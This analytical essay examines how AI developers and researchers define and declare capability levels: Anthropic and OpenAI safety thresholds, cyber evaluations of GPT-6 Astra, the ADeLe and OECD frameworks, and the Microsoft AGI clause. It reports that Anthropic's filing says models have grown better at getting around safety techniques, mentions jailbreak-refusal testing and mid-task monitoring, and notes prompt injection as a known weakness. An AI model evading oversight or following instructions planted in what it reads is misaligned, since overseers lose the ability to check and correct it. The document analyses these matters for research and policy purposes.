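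As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy allows for this by covering a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". There is a good reason to rely on expectations, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But the declared level is then a forecast, and outsiders have little to check it against, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

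### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on the possibility that GPT-6 Astra was over the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By September, it had results from public and private benchmarks and from expert-led assessments, which gave it more direct evidence when it declared the model Critical.

Astra scored 100% on one public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious software flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and produced working attacks on both.

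This is stronger evidence than Anthropic had about Opus 4.6, because success shows that a model can do a task, while a model that fails might succeed with better tools. Applying the threshold still required judgement, because it refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI did not say how many that is. The examples OpenAI described in detail involve one browser and one operating system, so someone with the same results could reasonably ask for successes against a wider range of targets before calling the model Critical.

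OpenAI released Astra despite its "Critical" label because it judged that its safety measures reduced the risk enough. These included delaying parts of the model's development, limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, training it to refuse more harmful requests, and monitoring that can stop it in the middle of a task. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The label therefore describes what Astra could do without safeguards rather than the risk from the released product.

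### A sound decision without a measurement

Anthropic was uncertain about Opus 4 and OpenAI was at first uncertain about Astra, but both may have been right to act. Suppose that missing a real danger costs 10 units and applying needless safeguards costs 1. Suppose also that safeguards prevent all of the harm and that their cost can be ignored when the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost is 10*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

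10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11

| Probability of danger | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 11 (about 9%) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.70 |

A developer who sees a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold should apply the safeguards, even though the model is probably harmless.

The cut-off depends on how burdensome a needless precaution is and how much harm the safeguards would prevent. If a needless precaution counts as a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the cut-off falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101. This helps to explain why Anthropic wrote a sabotage report for Opus 4.6, since the required security was already in place and writing a report is a small burden compared with a catastrophe. If the safeguards would stop only half of the harm, the cut-off rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6. Two developers with identical test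 results could therefore reasonably declare different levels.

The same reasoning shows what a developer loses when a test is saturated. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% probability that a model is dangerous. On a good rule-out test, 60% of harmless models but only 5% of dangerous ones would get a low score. A low score would reduce the probability to about 2%, and the developer could safely skip the safeguards. A high score would raise it to 37%. If every new model gets a high score, the probability stays at 20%, which is above the cut-off. The developer then applies the safeguards because it can no longer rule out the danger, even though the test has given it no new evidence that the model is dangerous.

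This works well for a company deciding about its own model, but less well for anyone else using the result. A government considering industry-wide rules needs to know how likely the danger is. From a declared level, it can infer at most that the probability was above a cut-off that the company did not publish. The reasoning could also justify almost any precaution if someone assumed that a disaster would do enough harm, so developers would need to defend their estimates of that harm as well as their tests.

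### Irregular's method

A developer can make part of the process more like measurement by fixing the rule that turns scores into a level. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, proposes such a rule. Irregular groups test tasks by difficulty, has the model attempt each task several times, and calculates the success rate at each difficulty. It plots these rates as a curve, which usually falls from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

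Here are results for an invented model:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 90% | 60% | 25% | 8% | 0% |

The curve crosses 10% between difficulties 4 and 5, and 50% between 3 and 4. Because the choice of rate changes where the crossing falls, the rate has to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

A low success rate makes sense as the threshold for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can often try again. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Someone relying on the model for ordinary work might choose 90% instead, which would put the same model at difficulty 2.

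Anyone who uses the same tasks, results and chosen rate will get the same level, which the survey of 16 staff could not guarantee. But the method depends on how well the tasks are sorted by difficulty. Tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a model, and a model might succeed at 8% of tasks at difficulty 4 but 12% at difficulty 5. Its curve would then cross 10% more than once, and the rule would not give a single level. If a model solved 40% of the hardest tasks, its curve would never reach 10%, and the test could show only that the model's level was above the top of the scale.

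Irregular accepts that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one. It treats which level is dangerous as a separate question. There may be several ways to carry out an attack, each requiring a different combination of abilities, and a model is a threat if it has all the abilities needed for any one of them. The method replaces judgement in scoring the tests, but someone still has to work out those combinations and decide what the score means for safety.

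### Critics and replies

AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's thresholds are vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat or only if it enables all of them. The cybersecurity threshold requires the model to automate attacks, but a model could be dangerous before then by making human attackers much more effective. OpenAI could fairly reply that a precise cut-off, such as 12% of novices, would suggest more accuracy than the tests can offer, but this doesn't justify leaving open whether the threshold means almost none of them or all.

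The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the timing of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves AI. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to become five times faster and stay that fast for several months. At that speed, seven months would bring almost three years' worth of progress before the threshold took effect. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress, and it can apply before the doubling happens.

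OpenAI has a partial answer, because a model also reaches Critical if it becomes better at research than human scientists, which could happen earlier. The post proposes a halt once an independent body finds that models can succeed half of the time at tasks that would take people two months. That would be easier to check than "several months" of faster progress. However, testers would need many tasks of that length, and the results would not directly show how fast AI was improving.

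Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, complained in May 2025 that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that it was applying the standard. After the change, the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's explanation is that the danger from biological weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen if someone finds a general way around the model's restrictions than if one of a few employees steals the model.

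Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but outsiders could not tell whether the new analysis or the deadline had led it to change the standard. A standard set in advance is useful partly because the company cannot adjust it when the deadline arrives. Anthropic could have avoided most of the suspicion by publishing the analysis months earlier.

A developer can also remove a threshold. OpenAI's original framework had a persuasion category, whose Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI should still track it. Google DeepMind came closer to this view later that year, when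 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework.

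## Profiles, scores and difficulty scales

Labels such as "Expert", "Agents" and "Critical" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever assigns them. Four groups have tried to improve on such labels by rating several abilities separately and explaining where each rating comes from. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed comparing AI systems with people on ten mental faculties. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten abilities and adds the results up to give one percentage. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates the difficulty of test questions and places models on the same scales. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025.

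| Framework | What it covers | Source of the ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's cognitive framework | Ten faculties | Tests taken by people and AI systems | Ten percentiles |
| A Definition of AGI | Ten abilities | Tests adapted from human psychology | One percentage |
| ADeLe | 18 kinds of difficulty | Answers to questions of known difficulty | 18 ability scores |
| AI Capability Indicators | Nine domains | Expert judgement | A level from 1 to 5 in each domain |

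### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

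Testers would build a profile in three steps:

1. Give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different difficulties. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

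Some of the uncertainty comes from poor tasks, tests that do not isolate the faculty, and AI systems giving different answers when they repeat a task. It also depends on the size of the human sample. For a system at the median, the 95% range runs from about the 40th to the 60th percentile with 100 people, and from about the 47th to the 53rd with 1,000.

The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good benchmarks for other faculties were public, so models might already have seen the questions. The paper therefore explains how to measure a system but reports no measurements. They were working with academics on private tests.

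Real profiles would also need careful reading. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least 50% of the sample. It outperforms half of the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only 1 person in 1,024 would be below the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the share would be larger, but still under half. Few people would be above the median on all ten either, so this standard is much harder to meet than being as able as the average person.

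### Choosing a human baseline

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks the AI system is given. Burnell and colleagues limit theirs to adults with an upper secondary education because many useful abilities develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling.

Such a general sample makes sense for attention or memory, which everybody uses, but for specialist knowledge it sets a lower standard than Levels of AGI, which compares systems with skilled adults.

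Testers also have to decide which tools to allow. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They say that people in the baseline should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but if both the system and the people look up the answers to a history quiz, their scores measure search rather than memory.

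They criticise earlier AGI benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted established human tests. Such tests usually come with data on how people perform, but those data apply to the original test, and a version rewritten for a language model may be easier or harder.

### AGI as a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and make each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The models did well on abilities that depend most on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories.

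This percentage is the share of the available points that a model earned, whereas Brockman's "70-80%" has no stated meaning. Each ability is worth at most ten points, so superhuman performance in mathematics cannot make up for poor memory.

Like Brockman's figure, though, the score is a poor guide to how long AGI will take. It rose 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two and a half years apart. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, but an ability on which models have made almost no progress could delay AGI for much longer.

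Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. This is a reasonable default, but very different systems can get the same total. A system with full marks for nine of the ten abilities and none for storing memories scores 90%, the same as a system with nine points out of ten for every ability. The first system would forget each day what it had learned about its job, while the second would be slightly below standard at everything. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives the first system 0% and the second 90%. That may be too harsh on the first, but it shows how much an overall score can depend on the formula.

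Freiesleben acknowledged that a theory of human intelligence may also not suit machines. In an article promoting their own method, the ADeLe Team point out that psychologists derived the theory by *factor analysis*, which looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together. This works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades developing varied tests. AI models change every few months, and attempts to find their underlying abilities have produced different results. One analysis found three abilities, another two and a third only one.

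The ADeLe Team explain part of the disagreement by noting that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models have or all lack, because such an ability explains none of the differences between them. This is also an argument for the human list. If no model can store long-term memories, a list based on people will reveal that the ability is missing when an analysis of the models' scores cannot.

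A list of human abilities has a similar gap, however, because it leaves out things that almost everyone can do. Hardly any adult who is asked to summarise a letter would obey orders written in it, so intelligence tests do not check for this, although it is a well-known weakness of language models.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A model's percentage of correct answers depends on the questions as much as on the model. Psychologists developed *item response theory* to separate the two. In one common version, each person has an ability *a* and each question has a difficulty *d*, both on the same scale:

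probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. The number *k* sets how sharply the probability falls as questions get harder. Researchers use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit many people's answers to many questions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this theory. The ADeLe Team objects that the index's scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and these keep changing. Exam boards limit this problem by reusing some old questions in new exams, but an old AI benchmark is little help once every new model answers nearly every question correctly.

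Zhou and colleagues avoid this by rating the difficulty of each question from a written description, without looking at how any model answered it. Of their 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it (its "volume"). Each scale runs from 0 to 5+ and has three example questions for each level. They separately rate how hard it is to guess the answer.

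One of their examples is a puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. As a check, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions for each scale. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. After they settled their differences, agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. Different raters can therefore use the scales consistently, though people outside the project might agree less. GPT-4o was also one of the two models that graded the answers and one of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

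Other researchers have used the ratings to make testing cheaper. *Scales++* (2025) describes using 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of questions.

### From success rates to an ability

Like Irregular, Zhou and colleagues read a model's level off a curve of success rates. To find its ability on one scale, they:

1. Sort the questions by their level on that scale, and drop any question that has a higher level on another scale. A question at level 3 for natural science and level 4 for logic does not count towards natural science, because a wrong answer might be the fault of the logic.
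2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises, on the assumption that success reaches zero by level 20.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. In practice they use the area under the curve, which is usually about the same and cannot be negative.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions left for it on the natural science scale, and its ability was 4.3. If testers repeated each level 5 question 500 times, the percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. The ability score is therefore a big improvement on an ordinary benchmark result, which changes when someone adds harder questions.

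An ability of 4.3 does not mean that the model can reliably answer questions at level 4. How reliable it is depends on the steepness of the curve, as these two invented models with the same ability show:

| Level of question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a gradual curve (*k* = 1) | 91% | 79% | 57% | 33% |
| Success rate with a steep curve (*k* = 3) | Over 99% | 98% | 71% | 11% |

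At level 3, one model fails about one question in five and the other about one in fifty. Anyone who wants to rely on a model therefore needs to see the whole curve as well as its ability score.

### What an ADeLe level means

For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues also give a general rule based on groups of people. A question is at level 3, for example, if a group of 1,000 people has at least a 95% chance of containing someone who can answer it, but a group of 100 does not. They define a question's level as the "highest" one whose group meets the 95% condition, but the rule makes sense only with the lowest, because a larger group always has a better chance.

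The share of people who can answer a question at each level follows from the rule. For a group of *n* people to have a 95% chance, the share has to be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Level | Size of group | Share of people who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

These levels are easier to check than those of the other three frameworks, because in principle anyone could give the questions to a large sample of people and count the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues noticed the pattern in education statistics and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb, rather than setting the levels by such a test. They also apply the rule loosely. A blind guess at a question with ten options succeeds one time in ten, which the rule puts at level 2, but they put it at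 level 1.

They also make the stronger claim that the levels form a ratio scale, so that a question at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. They say that doubling the level halves the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), but this isn't true of the curve they fit. For a model with an ability of 4 and a *k* of 1, the log odds are 3 at level 1 and 2 at level 2, a fall of one third. The log odds fall by the same amount from each level to the next, so if the curves fit well, the levels form an interval scale, which is still much more informative than an ordinal one.

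The scale is weakest at the top. Very few questions were at level 5 or above, and the best models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1, answered many of the hardest ones correctly. Some of these models' ability scores were above 5, beyond the levels that GPT-4o could assign.

Estimates that far beyond the tested levels are sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly at level 4 and 90% at level 5. A curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 7.9. If the second figure were 88%, the curve would cross at 7.1. Assuming that success reaches zero by level 20 makes the estimate steadier but adds no evidence about the model.

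Zhou and colleagues say that their scales do not saturate. The scales have no upper limit, but the supply of hard questions is limited, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10+, which would apply only to questions already rated 5+.

### Predicting new results

To test the ratings' predictive validity, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each language model to predict, from the difficulty ratings, which questions the language model would answer correctly. They measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUROC. This is the probability that the statistical model gives a randomly chosen question that the language model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

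They tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks it had not seen and on entire benchmarks it had not seen. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also tried using fewer ratings:

| Information used for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
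| Only unusualness, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The text of the question, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The full set of ratings gave the best predictions for new tasks and new benchmarks. Its predicted probabilities were also more accurate, and on new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the specially trained language model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the predictor took four seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas the language model took 300 hours to train on a specialised chip.

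These results are good evidence for the difficulty ratings but weaker evidence for the ability scores, because the predictor learned from the ratings and the model's past answers and never used the 18 ability scores. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that compares a model's abilities directly with the demands of a question, and called its results satisfactory, especially for large models.

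The table also gives reasons to doubt that ADeLe has found 18 separate abilities. Six ratings predict almost as well as 19. The three ratings that describe only how familiar, long and guessable a question is, and not any ability, predict much better than chance on their own.

Predictions for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar ones, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Most leading models now reason at length, so the figure for o1 is probably the better guide to how well the method would work today.

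The method has so far covered only text questions with one checkable answer. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long outputs or several valid answers, which are common in real jobs. An ADeLe profile is therefore little evidence of whether an agent could finish a week-long project.

It is more useful for checking what a benchmark measures. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the makers said they were measuring with those the ratings showed. The best overlap was 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. For example, the makers of a test based on civil service exams presented it as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also require a good deal of knowledge.

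### The OECD's indicators

The OECD's indicators cover robots and computer vision as well as language models. Different experts wrote the scale for each domain, and level 5 usually describes something close to full human ability. The OECD issued them in beta form because it wanted more input from AI researchers and psychologists. It placed the AI systems of the time as follows:

| Domain | Level | Main evidence |
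|---|---|---|
| Language | About 3 | Benchmarks for half of roughly 40 types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 1 to 3, depending on the aspect | Benchmarks and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Examples of AI's work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Benchmarks with questions rated by difficulty |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | The design of the systems |
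| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and judgements of 32 component skills |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

The OECD does not sell AI models, so it has no product to promote with high ratings. It also explains what kind of evidence supports each placement. But the evidence varies a lot in quality, and there is no common rule for turning it into a level.

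Each level also combines several characteristics. ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction, although AIBO has a body and ChatGPT is better at solving social problems. In problem solving, the OECD put language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve. Splitting intelligence into nine domains therefore reduces the weighting problem but does not remove it.

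Some of the examples are hard to reconcile with the order of the levels. At level 1 for metacognition, a robot works out how to make vichyssoise for guests who cannot eat lactose, gets the ingredients and cooks it. At level 5, an assistant finds a file whose name refers to an eclipse and emails it to someone. The scale is meant to rate only the thinking involved, which may explain the order. Even so, an AI agent with computer access could easily do the level 5 task, while very few robots could do the level 1 task.

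The placements date from the period of GPT-4 and ChatGPT 4o, so they are a poor guide to current systems. Experts would have to judge the evidence again to update them, whereas a new ADeLe profile mainly requires running the questions on the new model.

The ADeLe Team object that the OECD's experts assigned levels instead of deriving them from test results, though they accept that this is simpler and can help policymakers. But José Hernández-Orallo, Kexin Jiang Chen and Patrick Kyllonen, who worked on ADeLe, also helped write the OECD's scales for metacognition and problem solving. The metacognition scale uses much the same method as ADeLe, rating the demands of each question and comparing them with models' results.

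### What a profile loses

A profile of 18 ability scores is harder for a newspaper to report than a single score, which can go in a headline such as "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI", even though that is not quite what the score means. A profile also gives a developer more results to choose from when announcing a new model, since almost any new model will set a record on at least one scale.

A more serious loss is that a profile includes no threshold for action. Someone has to turn it back into a yes-or-no decision about whether to apply a safeguard. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes "level gates", minimum scores in every family of abilities. A system reaches a level only if it passes all the gates, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no test data.

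Gates are clear, but they make a system's level depend on its weakest result. Errors also accumulate across gates. Suppose a system is good enough to pass each gate 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 60% with ten gates and 40% with 18.

Requiring a minimum in every family would be a mistake for dangerous abilities because, as Irregular points out, a model is a threat if it has the abilities needed for any one kind of attack. It would make more sense to rate the demands of a dangerous task and compare them with the model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4.

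This is more informative than a single level because it shows which ability the model still lacks. A developer could track that ability in each new model and prepare safeguards before it reached 4. But with predictions as uncertain as those for o1 on new benchmarks, the developer would still have to test the model on the dangerous task itself. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that their profiles are no substitute for testing a system on the work that people will give it.

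## Research goals, investors and public expectations

Announcing a level can change what researchers work on, where investors put their money and what the public expects, even if the level measures nothing.

### Levels as research goals

AGI is too distant and disputed a goal to help researchers much in deciding what to do next year. Levels divide it into stages, and Morris and colleagues hoped they would also help people identify where they disagree. Two researchers who argue about whether a model is AGI may mean different things by the term. If they argue instead about whether it is Competent on most cognitive tasks, they can soon tell whether they disagree about the model's results or about the meaning of "most".

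More specific goals are more useful to researchers. OpenAI's measurements for its "automated research intern" showed which kinds of research work its agents were still bad at, and its researchers can act on that.

Levels have done less to coordinate the wider field. In 2026, Google DeepMind was still proposing how to measure progress, and Forrester uses its own definition of "competent AGI".

### The case against AGI as a goal

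*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by 16 researchers, including all three authors of *Unsocial Intelligence*. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that gives a whole field its direction. The paper names six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

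| Trap | The harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | News stories that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Calling a model's ability to link objects with their context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat political and ethical choices as technical ones | Definitions of intelligence that ignore the question of which abilities are desirable |
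| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals a field adopts | Chasing top benchmark scores for money and reputation |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a system's generality to put off decisions about its purpose | Papers that aim for generality without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say | Claims that AI can replace experts, made without consulting them |

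Of the traps that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, bad science is the most closely related to measurement. They say that machine-learning researchers often present exploratory work, which looks for interesting patterns, as if it tested a hypothesis stated in advance. If a team gives a model ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a positive result by luck alone, the chance of at least one lucky result is about 40%. A team looking for "progress toward AGI" could then report whichever test came out well, which it could not do if it had committed in advance to reporting a particular test.

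Generality debt is a good description of the questions that Morris and colleagues left for whoever rates a system.

The paper recommends more specific goals, more varied goals and methods, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects. It supports the call for variety partly with the history of deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry invested heavily in rule-based expert systems. A field that directs most of its computing power towards one idea of AGI could repeat that mistake.

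Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough to make it a good goal. They accept that Morris and colleagues may have reduced the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and they cannot rule out that others could keep AGI as a goal while avoiding the traps. But they think many people like the goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having a variety of goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" raise such high expectations that careful definitions will not stop people from exaggerating.

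The point about variety is a strong objection to levels, because a set of levels leads to a single goal. The point about specificity is weaker, since a level can be as specific as its author likes. The paper also gives examples of each trap but doesn't compare research that invokes AGI with similar research that doesn't. Researchers would be tempted to chase benchmark scores even without any talk of AGI. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. They defend this goal by arguing that researchers already have good methods for finding out whether a technology meets people's needs.

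### Showing the levels to investors

OpenAI wrote its five levels with investors in mind. In July 2024 it planned to share them with investors and others outside the company, according to PYMNTS. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), the Bloomberg reporters who made the levels public, wrote that OpenAI would also ask investors for feedback.

Investors can give a company useful feedback on whether a scale is clear, but they are poor judges of where its levels should fall, because their shares may be worth more if the company seems close to the top level.

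### The AGI clause

By then, a great deal of money already depended on another capability label. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed this condition through almost seven years of announcements and news reports:

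| Date | How the companies would know AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No published test | Microsoft would help sell "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel of experts verifies it | Exclusive rights, shared revenue and access to research methods |
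| April 2026 | They no longer need to know | Nothing in the published terms |

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It solved this by licensing its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft and excluding AGI from the deal. The weakness was that Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if OpenAI's own board judged that a system met the charter's vague definition of AGI.

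The profit definition that The Information reported was more concrete because accountants can count profits, but profits are a poor measure of intelligence. A chatbot with a billion users that earned $20 a year in profit from each would take five years to earn $100 billion. If a price war cut the profit to $10 per user, the same chatbot would take ten years. The definition also required only the ability to generate the profits. This brought back some of the judgement that the figure was meant to remove, because the companies could disagree about what a system would earn if OpenAI charged more.

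In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so the companies would no longer rely on OpenAI's declaration alone. The new terms also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.

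The panel separated the company making the claim from the people judging it, which few capability-level frameworks do. But the announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would use, and both companies still had a large financial stake in the verdict. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year until the verdict. A verdict two years earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it might recover $2.7 billion through its shares, leaving it $7.3 billion worse off.

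In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they removed the condition. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, it will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a financial substitute for AGI, then an outside judge, before they decided to stop using the label. This suggests that AGI was a poor basis for a contract, but doesn't prove that nobody could define it well enough, since both companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for example, gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and it said the changes were meant to provide simplicity and predictability.

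### What the companies told investors in their filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must describe its business and risks in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over important false statements in the filing, so a claim about capability is riskier there than at a press briefing.

OpenAI filed its draft confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders could not check whether it mentioned AGI or the five levels (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, Altman published a separate statement with three goals, one of which was to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". In another, prospectus-like document for investors, OpenAI named its dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power as a risk (*OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). By late October, the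 share sale looked likely to happen in 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's S-1 filing became public on October 26. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%. The filing from SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, had 38 out of more than 250, or about 15% at most. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned that its ability to measure whether models share its goals "may decline", because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques.

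These warnings describe possible harms and do not depend on any numbered level. But the November 10 amendment disclosed to investors that Anthropic had met the capability threshold for automated AI research.

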